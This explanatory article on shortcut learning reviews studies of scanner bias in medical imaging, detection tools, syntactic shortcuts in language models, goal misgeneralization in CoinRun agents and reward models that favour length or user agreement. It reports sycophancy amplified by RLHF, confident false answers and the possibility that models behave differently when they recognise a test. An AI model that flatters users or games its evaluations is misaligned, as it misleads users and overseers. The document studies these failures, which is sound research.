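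Each scanner had its own faults, such as broken sensors that left streaks and electrical noise that left rings. The researchers corrected the images until most of the visible differences had gone, but a network still identified the scanner with an AUC of 1.0. The AUC was 0.98 when the network was given only a 3-millimetre square, about 1% of the picture, at six wavelengths of light, and 0.74 when it was given such a square at a single wavelength.

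A network that can identify the scanner doesn't necessarily use it to diagnose disease. To find out when it does, the researchers selected training images so that illness and scanner were correlated to different degrees. If each scanner supplies the same number of images, and half of all the images show patients with the disease, the strength of the correlation is simply

φ = share with the disease on scanner 1 − share with the disease on scanner 2

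The researchers also used negative values, which only reverse the scanners' roles. At a strength of 0.5, the shares are 75% and 25%. A network trained on such data did well on test images with the same or a stronger correlation, but its AUC fell steadily as the correlation in the test images weakened and then reversed. A network trained without the correlation performed about equally well whatever the correlation in the test images.

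The networks used the shortcut because the disease was hard to diagnose from these images, with an AUC of about 0.77. At a strength of 0.5, a rule based only on the scanner has an AUC of 0.75, and networks recognise the scanner much more easily than the disease. Bias was already evident at 0.25, where the shares would be 62.5% and 37.5%. A difference of that size could easily arise if one clinic sees sicker patients than another. At a strength of 1, the networks diagnosed people by the scanner alone.

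The two scanners were different versions of the same model, so identical machines might differ less. But even one machine can produce this problem. If researchers scan healthy volunteers first and patients a year later, sensor ageing will correlate with disease.

A materials science study shows that a network can be equally accurate with or without a shortcut. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* reports that Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University published the study in *Communications Materials* in October 2026. They trained two networks to estimate, from X-ray diffraction patterns, how much of a titanium alloy was in each of two crystal phases. Both networks had first learned from ordinary photographs, and one had also learned from simulated diffraction patterns. The researchers then trained both on the same 250 real patterns.

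Both networks were accurate in conventional tests, but the one trained without simulations relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the other used the Bragg reflections, which the crystals themselves produce. This is an example of underspecification, and it suggests that knowledge of physics can steer a network towards the intended rule even if the real data can't. The result shows that a good test score is weak evidence about what a network has learned, but it concerns one alloy and a small dataset, so it doesn't show how often accurate networks rely on unintended features.

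### Scoring by subgroup

The simplest check for a suspected shortcut is to measure the classifier's performance separately on cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, researchers have found that networks for detecting a collapsed lung can rely on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. Here, the check would use patients who have a collapsed lung but no drain yet, who are also the patients who most need a diagnosis.

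Suppose the drain points to the right answer in 95% of a hospital's X-rays and to the wrong one in the other 5%. A model gets 98% of the first group right and 60% of the second. Its average accuracy is

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%

The model's average accuracy looks excellent, although it misclassifies 40% of the cases in which the drain is misleading. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, is therefore 60%. A second model that scored 95% in both groups would have a lower average, so anyone choosing by average accuracy would pick the model that relies on drains.

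The choice depends on the share *a* of cases that follow the shortcut. The first model has the better average if

98a + 60(1 − a) > 95

which means that *a* must be above about 92%. In an emergency department where the drain misleads half the time, the first model would score only 79%.

It is also important to separate people with the disease from people without it. In the photoacoustic study, the biased networks tended to call people ill on one scanner and healthy on the other. Here are some invented numbers for a model of this kind, assuming that half the people on each scanner are ill:

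| | Scanner 1 | Scanner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people correctly identified | 90% | 50% |
| Healthy people correctly identified | 50% | 90% |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 70% |

Comparing the overall accuracies would suggest that the model treats the two scanners alike. The bias appears only in the four separate groups.

The main practical difficulty is that the important groups are small. A test set of 1,000 X-rays would contain about 50 in which the drain misleads. If the model gets 30 of those right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on them runs from about 46% to 74%. A test set of 100 X-rays would contain only about five, and a model that gets 60% of such cases right would get all five right in about 8% of test sets. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that this shortage makes choosing between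 models unreliable when data are scarce.

Splitting the data into many small groups can make a model look weak on one of them by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in every group, and it is tested on 16 groups of 50 cases each, its lowest score will typically be about 82%. A bad score for one small group therefore needs checking on new cases, like any other finding from a search through many candidates.

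Even a reliable performance gap between groups doesn't show what caused it. The review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes tests by Glocker and colleagues, who measured performance as the share of true cases a model flags minus the share of non-cases it flags. In detecting fluid around the lungs, the models' performance was 10.7–11.6% lower for Black patients than the average across groups. In recognising X-rays with no abnormality, it was 6.8–7.8% lower than average for women. A shortcut could produce such gaps, but so could a lack of training images from the group or real differences in how the disease looks. If hospital records don't show which patients had a drain, someone has to check the X-rays to identify them before the model can be scored on that subgroup.

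### Heat maps

A heat map colours each part of a picture by how much that part contributed to the model's answer. This can suggest a shortcut that nobody had thought of. Researchers used a heat map to discover that an image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photographs.

In the photoacoustic study, the maps showed that when scanner and disease were uncorrelated, the networks mostly used the centre of the image, where one would expect signs of the disease. As the correlation got stronger, the networks relied more on noisy regions deep in the tissue and on pixels above the skin, where there is no tissue. When the correlation was at full strength, the maps showed an arc that matched one scanner's electrical noise.

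This is convincing evidence of a shortcut, but a map that highlights the right place doesn't rule one out. It shows which part of the image the model uses, but not which property of that part. Geirhos and colleagues discuss a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant. A heat map could correctly highlight the animal's body without revealing that the network didn't use its shape. Properties of the whole image, such as sharpness and contrast, have no location to highlight. And since a network can identify a photoacoustic scanner from a tiny square of tissue, a map centred on tissue can't prove that a diagnosis doesn't depend on the scanner.

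People also have to interpret the maps, which is slow for thousands of pictures. A method called SpRAy groups similar maps so a researcher can look at a few typical ones from each group. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few cases went against the shortcut, even though those few cases are the ones the researcher most needs to find.

### Removing part of the picture

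A heat map only suggests what a model relies on, but removing part of the picture can test this. One such test removes the part that should determine the answer. If the model still gives the same answer, something else must be enough to produce it. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that described a picture of a green hillside with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep.

The other version removes the suspected shortcut and checks whether the classifier's answers change. Cropping can remove a background, as it did for the camera-trap pictures of animals.

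Removing part of a picture can miss a pattern that is spread over the whole picture. When the photoacoustic researchers cut away the region above the skin, where one scanner's streaks were worst, a network could still identify the scanner perfectly. Blacking out an object can also leave its outline visible, so a hidden drain might still be recognisable by its shape.

The test can also suggest a shortcut where there is none. Covering part of an X-ray with a black rectangle may lower a network's accuracy just because no training image had one. A tester can check for this by covering parts of the picture that shouldn't matter with rectangles of the same size and seeing whether accuracy falls by as much. Replacing the region with the corresponding part of another picture is often better, because the result looks more natural. Shah and colleagues did this by shuffling digits between images, but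 few real images divide so neatly into parts that can be swapped.

### Changing one feature at a time

A more precise test changes one feature of the input and leaves everything else the same. Because this is an intervention, it can show that the feature affects the model's answer even if nobody understands the rest of the network.

The method works well for text, because a program can delete or replace a word without disturbing the others. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate it for classifiers that sort text into categories. One of their tests uses MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Pairs that contain the word "never" are more often contradictions, with odds 2.86 times as high. If a third of the pairs without the word are contradictions, about 59% of the pairs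 with it are. The program looks for patterns of this kind and tests them in four steps:

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that a computer can check, such as whether a sentence contains "never".
2. The program keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.
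3. It looks at the cases where a pattern points to the wrong label. If the classifier gives that label more often there than in similar cases without the pattern, it may be relying on the pattern.
4. A language model rewrites the sentences to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, for instance by changing "he never eats meat" to "he avoids meat". A second language model checks the meaning. The program then measures how far the classifier's probability for the suspect label falls.

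Ravuru and Srivastava trained two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI and confirmed that BERT relied on 9 of the 10 final patterns and RoBERTa on 6. Some patterns associated with the contradiction label affected BERT but not RoBERTa. For classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative, the method found correlations in the data but none that the classifiers relied on. A correlation in the training data therefore does not always become a shortcut, and two models trained on the same data can differ in which correlations they use.

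The numbers of confirmed patterns may be somewhat too high. If a sentence contained several suspicious patterns, the program by default tried to remove them together, so a fall in probability could count as evidence for every pattern removed, even if only one caused it. A stricter version removes one pattern and keeps the others, but Ravuru and Srivastava used it only for a task on abusive comments. The test also relies on a language model to judge whether a rewritten sentence keeps its meaning. If the model misses a change in meaning, the classifier may be right to change its answer, but the test could count that change as evidence of a shortcut.

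Changing one feature at a time can also miss shortcuts when any one of them is enough to produce the same answer. Suppose a skin-cancer model labels a picture "malignant" whenever it contains either a ruler or a doctor's pen mark. If a picture contains both, removing only one doesn't change the label. To detect these shortcuts, the tester has to remove both or use pictures that contain just one.

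The more basic limit is that a person or program has to come up with the feature first. UNMASK can propose only patterns that fit in a line of code, so it can propose the word "never" but not sarcasm. Images are harder still, because nobody can list the properties a network might pick up from a scanner.

### Screening the data before training

All these methods need a trained model. Finding possible shortcuts in the data first would take less work. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026) gives an example from Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins University. A dataset combines pictures from a cancer clinic, where doctors often put a ruler beside a growth to track its size, with pictures from a general skin clinic, which has a different camera. A network can learn to associate the ruler and the cancer clinic's camera with cancer.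 A phone photo of a mole contains neither clue. Unberath says that "we have zero control over what the model uses to make the prediction." This is a little too strong, since developers can choose the training data, and his group's tool is meant to help them choose it better.

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool that researchers at Johns Hopkins and the US Food and Drug Administration developed. It extends a method for medical images that some of the same researchers introduced in *Data AUDIT* (2023). For each recorded attribute A, such as the patient's age or the year of the picture, G-AUDIT measures how much A reveals about the diagnosis Y and tests whether a network could work out A from the picture X. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it reveals a lot about Y and a network could work it out from X.

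The first quantity is called utility. It is the mutual information between A and Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis, measured in bits, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once somebody knows A. Suppose half the growths in a dataset are malignant, and the presence or absence of a ruler matches the diagnosis in 90% of the pictures. The uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the utility is 0.53. If the ruler matches in 63% of the pictures, the utility is only about 0.05. (G-AUDIT also adjusts for chance agreement and for the number of categories.)

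To estimate the second quantity, detectability, the researchers train a separate network to guess A from X and measure how much its guesses reveal about the true A. If the disease affects both the picture and how often the attribute occurs, the network could guess which clinic took a picture just by recognising cancer. To prevent this, they train separate networks on the malignant and the benign pictures.

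They applied the tool to a public set of 25,331 pictures of skin growths, leaving out those with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the picture | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

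The most suspicious attributes describe the picture, not the patient. The researchers had resized all the pictures to the same size, but a network could still predict their original height, which probably indicates the camera or the clinic. A network could detect skin colour moderately well, but skin colour was almost no help in predicting the diagnosis in this dataset, so it wasn't a likely shortcut for that task. An audit that checked only age, sex and skin colour would have missed the main risks.

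To see how much damage an attribute with a utility as low as 0.05 could do, the researchers added an artificial mark to the pictures and chose how often it matched the diagnosis. They trained a network on these pictures and tested it on others in which the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. When the mark was about as informative as the year or the image height, the AUC fell by roughly 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and its relation to the diagnosis reversed completely. The loss at another clinic would probably be smaller.

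G-AUDIT also works on text and tables. In medical notes that researchers had checked for stigmatizing language about patients, the clinical specialty was a more likely shortcut than race or sex for two of three tasks. A model that relied on specialty could still treat patients differently by race or sex, because about 95% of pediatrics patients were Black and all obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female. In 34,386 intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature.

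The tool can't distinguish legitimate clues from shortcuts. A good symptom also has high utility and detectability, so someone who knows the subject has to review the list. The tool also covers only attributes that appear in the records. If nobody noted which pictures contain a ruler, the ruler won't be on the list, although the year or the clinic might point to it. Like the second step of UNMASK, the tool identifies possible shortcuts without showing that any particular model uses them.

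Finding an attribute inside a trained network also doesn't show that the network uses it to make predictions. In the photoacoustic study, networks trained on balanced data still held information about the scanner in their early layers, but diagnosed people about equally well on both scanners. Researchers who find an attribute this way still need to run a subgroup or editing test to check whether it affects the predictions.

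These methods can also raise false alarms. *SHORTKIT-ML* compared 12 of them on artificial data with shortcuts of controlled strength. Three reported a shortcut when there wasn't one. Requiring at least 7 of the 12 to agree eliminated the false alarms, but would also have missed a weak shortcut that only 5 methods detected. A hospital that can easily check an alarm with a subgroup test should require fewer methods to agree, because missing a shortcut may lead to a wrong diagnosis, which is worse than spending an afternoon on a false alarm.

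## Testing whether a language model or agent has learned the task or a surface pattern

Shortcuts are harder to find in a language model or an agent (a system that acts step by step to reach a goal) than in a classifier, because a language model can answer a question in many ways and an agent can succeed by many routes. Training favours easy patterns in all three, so a system can score well either because it has learned the task or because it has learned a surface pattern. To find out which, researchers look for situations in which the two would lead to different behaviour.

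### Sentences that give away their subject

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) describes a sentence by its syntactic template, the sequence of its parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and a participle. If most training sentences with this template are about geography, a language model can learn to associate the template with geography and rely less on the words. In the paper's example, a model that answers "France" to this question gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template but no meaning.

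They tested this with a dataset whose templates they controlled. They took 17 kinds of facts from a database built on Wikipedia, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work, and gave each kind its own neutrally worded template. For countries, one version was "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". They trained OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on these sentences and measured how often the models supplied the right Y. They then reworded the templates and used them for other kinds of facts, for example by putting a place and its country into the genre template.

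The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The examples are rewordings of the question about Paris.

| Version | Example | Usual subject | Another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Where is Paris located? | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.93 | 0.56 |
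| Random words, same parts of speech | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with new grammar | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Moving the exact template to another subject cut accuracy by more than half. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters lost 0.51 and 0.41, so a larger model was no safer. Within the usual subject, substituting antonyms reduced accuracy as little as substituting synonyms, although the antonyms ruined the meaning. Random words reduced accuracy to 0.13, so the right sequence of parts of speech was not enough by itself. The "Paris clouded" example therefore looks rather unusual.

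The drop is less surprising given the neutral wording. A "fundamental association" could be with a country, a genre or an employer, so the template was almost the only sign of which fact to give. The experiment shows that models learn such a cue when it is useful, but not how often they would follow it when the wording clearly called for a different fact.

A model might also answer "France" because it links Paris with France whatever the question is. Shaib and colleagues separate this kind of memory from reliance on syntax by comparing the whole pattern of scores:

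| What the model relies on | Meaning kept | Meaning broken | Template from another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task itself | High | Low | High if the meaning is kept |
| Memory of the pair | High | High | High |
| Memory of the prompt | High for the exact wording only | Low | Low |
| Words typical of the subject | High, except for paraphrases | Low | Low |
| Syntax typical of the subject | High, except perhaps for paraphrases | High | Low |

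If the model has memorised the pair, changing the sentence around it makes no difference. If it relies on syntax, it can answer a nonsensical question in a familiar template but not a sensible question in a different one.

This is harder to apply to a finished model, because outsiders rarely know which templates appeared with which subjects in its training data. Shaib and colleagues instead sorted prompts by the model's own answers. They counted prompts that it got right in their exact wording as in-domain and prompts that it got wrong as cross-domain, then reworded both groups. On tweet sentiment prompts reworded with synonyms, GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.69 in-domain and 0.36 cross-domain, and OLMo-2-7B's was 0.85 and 0.48. They interpret these gaps as signs of reliance on syntax.

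Sorting prompts by whether the model first gets them right produces a gap in accuracy after rewording, even if syntax plays no part. Suppose half the prompts are easy, and a model gets 90% of them right in any wording. The other half are hard, and it gets 30% right. Three quarters of the prompts it first gets right are easy, so it will get 75% of that group right after rewording. Only one in eight of the prompts it first gets wrong is easy, so it will get 37.5% of that group right. A better test would sort the templates by where they came from.

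The evidence on finished models is much weaker than the evidence from the controlled dataset. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick speculative because they could not confirm that these models were trained on the data in question. They also did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, so the results may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

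### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Rewording a task tests whether a model's success relies on the original wording. A harder test gives the model a new task that depends on the same underlying facts.

Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets from geometric patterns, such as their elliptical orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those patterns with laws that also solve other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits had also learned such laws. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted new positions almost perfectly, leaving less than 0.01% of the variation unexplained.

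They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet, which by Newton's law is

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces as examples, and the network's estimates of the rest were poor. In a larger test, they used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Applied to the network's outputs for five samples of solar systems, it returned five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance plays no part at all. As a check, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that bases its estimate on the two most similar known cases. From that method's outputs, the program recovered Newton's law all five times.

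Vafa and colleagues' general method, the inductive bias probe, trains a model on many small made-up tasks that all depend on the same underlying state, and compares its answers on new cases. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some patterns over others when several fit the data.

One of their examples has a walker in a corridor with five positions, who starts at position 1. Walk A is right, right, left, and walk B is a single step right, so both end at position 2. Walk C is right, right, and ends at position 3. Now paint each position black or white at random, train the model on the colours for some walks, and have it guess the colours for others. Repeat this with many random paintings. Three imaginary models would do roughly as follows:

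| What the model tracks | A and B get the same colour | A and C get the same colour |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 100% | 50% |
| Number of steps right | About 50% | 100% |
| Nothing (it gives one colour to every walk) | 100% | 100% |

The probe's two measures are

respecting state = P(same answer | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both measures are necessary because a model that gives every walk the same colour respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish between any states.

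In the five-position corridor, a transformer always predicted a legal next move but scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In the board game Othello, the transformer predicted legal moves 99.9% of the time but scored 0.70 and 0.62. One reason for the low scores seems to be that the transformer was more likely to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same moves. This is a sensible shortcut for a network that only has to predict legal moves.

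### What a failed test says about understanding

One objection to concluding that the orbit network understands nothing about gravity is that its training data lacked some of the necessary information. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the simulated planets were so much lighter than their sun that their mass had practically no effect on their paths, so nobody could work out the mass from such an orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by supplying two known forces from each test system, which would let the network infer the part of the formula that stays constant. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. The network still did not recover the law of gravity.

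A low score is also evidence only that the network hasn't learned the theory the tester had in mind. Five inconsistent force laws are good evidence that it doesn't use Newton's law, but it may have learned another consistent description, such as something like Kepler's ellipses, which are enough to predict positions. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to specify the theory in advance.

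Their own results also show that a model can do badly on the probe and still have learned something useful about the state. They trained transformers to tell which player had more pieces on an Othello board. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, against 75% for one trained from scratch.

It is easier for a user to decide what to rely on a model for than to decide whether it understands its task. The orbit network is reliable for predicting positions in solar systems like those in its training data, but not for calculating forces. "Understanding" may be the wrong word to argue about, because people mean different things by it. A baseball player who catches a ball by keeping the angle of his gaze constant could not calculate the forces on it, and whether he understands its flight depends on which meaning is used.

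General language models have read about Newton's law, so they might do better. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 times and the force at 10 of them, and had them estimate the force at the rest. Most of the estimates were poor. But the prompt didn't identify the values as forces, so a model that can state the law could fail because it didn't connect the law with those values. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better. Any test of this kind is also weaker evidence about ordinary use if a model can recognise the test and behave differently in it.

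### Confident false statements

People often try to catch a language model's false statements, or hallucinations, by measuring its confidence. For example, they ask it the same question ten times and distrust the answer if the replies vary. This works if the model is unsure whenever it lacks the fact. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* that this method works badly when a surface pattern supplies a plausible answer.

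Researchers invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the attribute, and otherwise the researchers chose it at random. They trained small models similar to GPT-2 on half of these people, then asked about some of them and about people outside the original set, whom they created by changing middle names. They tested whether several detectors could separate the two groups using either the model's internal activity or its uncertainty about its words. Some worked well when ρ was 0, but most failed when it was 0.9. The same happened with SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model that they trained further on the invented people.

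Some simple arithmetic shows why. If ρ is 0.9 and there are 100 possible birthplaces, the surname alone identifies the birthplace with a probability of

0.9 + 0.1 × 1/100 ≈ 0.90

A model can therefore be 90% confident in a guess about somebody it has never encountered, and a detector that flags answers below 80% confidence won't flag it. The confidence is justified in the sense that nine out of ten such guesses about real strangers would be right. But a reader will take the guess for a remembered fact and can't tell from the answer whether it is wrong.

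Wang and colleagues also proved, for a simplified class of models, that a model that generalises well will learn strong correlations of this kind and so be confident about cases it has never seen. A model that only memorised its examples would be easy to check but useless on new cases.

Training the models to answer "I don't know" about strangers did not solve the problem. As ρ rose, they gave that answer about strangers less often. They also answered fewer questions about known people correctly, mostly because they refused to answer questions they should have been able to answer. Larger models were no better, although the largest had only about a billion parameters.

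To see whether the problem affects widely used models, Wang and colleagues put factual questions from a benchmark called SimpleQA to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. They estimated how strongly a question and an answer are associated from Wikipedia:

association = articles that mention both / articles that mention either

In one question, the model had to name the academic society that elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It named the Association for Computing Machinery, but the right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" had an association of 0.0785 with the wrong society, about eight times its association with the right one.

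Across the benchmark, models answered more confidently and consistently when the association was stronger. The researchers could run the full set of detectors on only two models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. For these models, most detectors were barely better than chance where the association was strongest. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because strongly associated topics may differ from others in many ways. The results may also not apply to the models of late 2026, or to systems that look facts up. But they are a good reason to check important answers against an outside source, even when the model seems sure.

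### Agents that ran past the coin

An agent can learn the wrong goal much as a language model can learn the wrong cue. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. The classic demonstration is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

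Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes this as potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent can do a lot of damage while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

A raw score can overstate how well an agent has learned the goal. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a rerun in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference may come only from the trained agent's better skill at avoiding monsters and lava, not from partly learning the goal. Because an agent will often touch the coin by accident on its way to the end of a level, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin.

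The researchers also tested which wrong goal the agent had learned. In training, heading for the wall at the end of the level and just moving right produced the same behavior, so they made the wall permeable to distinguish the two. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it carried on through it, as it would if it had learned just to move right. But the part of the system that estimates future reward had learned a different shortcut. It gave its highest values just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them.

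These failures depended on an almost perfect correlation in training. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an independent replication, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could also handle coins placed elsewhere in it.

It is hard to predict which feature an agent will learn to follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape tended to matter more than colour in 108 agents trained to reach coloured shapes in small mazes.

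Their agents' choices between unfamiliar objects were fairly consistent all the same. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and modelled the choices as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in the remaining pairs about 90% of the time. An agent that had first learned to seek one object and then another still valued features of the first, so a test for only the most recent goal could miss an older one. The agents were small networks in simple mazes, and agents built on the language models of late 2026 may behave differently.

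### Reward models that favour length or agreement

In CoinRun the reward was correct, but the agent learned the wrong thing from it. When companies train language models on human preferences, the reward itself can contain a shortcut. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred ones higher scores, usually with the same formula Brown and Young used for objects. The companies then train the language model to earn high scores.

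*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models by changing one feature of an answer at a time: its length, use of lists, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions contained traces of rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The paper tested four reward models built on Gemma 2 and Llama 3, and three general models that developers use as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

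Some of these features can make an answer better, so the models' choices need to be compared with people's. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, so the models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed in more than half of the pairs. The reward models chose the more agreeable answer about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time, while the general models chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

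Newer reward models don't always have the same biases as older ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, three from the Skywork family, one from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one based on DeBERTa. It paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with short and long versions of the correct answers. A model with no length bias would choose the correct answer equally often whether it was short or long. The DeBERTa model chose the correct answer more often when it was long, but several of the newer models chose it more often when it was short. The developers of those newer models had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

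All five reward models still favoured agreement with the user. When Fein and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that a reward model could answer correctly, the models preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The DeBERTa model agreed with 63% of wrong suggestions and 60% of right ones, so whether the user was right made little difference. The Allen Institute's model agreed with 58% of wrong suggestions but almost all of the right ones. These are open models, and the private reward models behind the leading systems of late 2026 may differ.

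Even a slight bias can have a large effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if raters favour agreement, the learned reward will too, and training can then amplify the tendency. (Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, and RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the standard theory, training changes the probability of each answer according to

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

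where a smaller β lets the model move further from its original behaviour. Suppose raters choose an agreeable answer over an equally good correction 55% of the time. The gap between the scores is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the model originally gave both answers equally often and β is 0.1, it will now agree e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as it corrects, which is 88% of the time. If β is 0.05, it will agree 98% of the time.

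Written principles may not prevent this. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the choices of Gemma, an open language model from Google. Gemma made those choices under the guidance of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

Penalising one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward model and subtracted points for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both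 changes.

Judged by length alone, this would have looked like a success. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of swap. They recommend measuring the language model's behaviour after training, including its confidence and agreement with users, even when the fix was meant to change only the length of its answers.

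## Testing a model outside the conditions it was trained on

Testing a model for one bias at a time is slow, and someone has to think of each bias first. Developers would therefore like to learn as much as they can from an ordinary test score, which is accuracy on held-out cases from the same conditions as the training data. The model with the highest score is often also the best in new conditions, but there are serious exceptions, and developers can't identify them from the score alone.

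### When accuracy in old and new conditions rises together

Classical theory offers only a loose guarantee. It limits the gap between a model's accuracy on familiar and on new data to some measure d of the distance between the two distributions:

|accuracy on familiar data − accuracy on new data| ≤ d

If d is 0.3, a model that is 90% accurate on familiar data could be between 60% and 100% accurate on new data, so a model with a better test score could easily do worse in use.

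Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a much tighter relation in practice. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on familiar data. For many pairs of datasets, the models fell almost exactly on a line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

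Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If a is 1 and b is −0.8, models that score 90%, 95% and 99% on familiar data will score about 68%, 80% and 94% on new data. All three do worse on the new data, but their ranking stays the same.

The line explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on photographs that other researchers had collected by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. It explained 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Training for longer, using more data or changing a network's size mostly moved models along the line. The fit was looser for camera-trap pictures from new sites, where the line explained 88% of the variation among networks first trained on ImageNet and 54% among the others.

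This line is itself a correlation that nobody fully understands. Miller and colleagues offer a theory for a simple artificial case, but they also found real cases where the line disappears. In one, models had to recognise tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals, which stain and photograph their slides differently. Models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals were anywhere from about 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing, to 95% accurate at a new one, so the new hospital could not have used their test scores to choose among them.

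### When better models do worse

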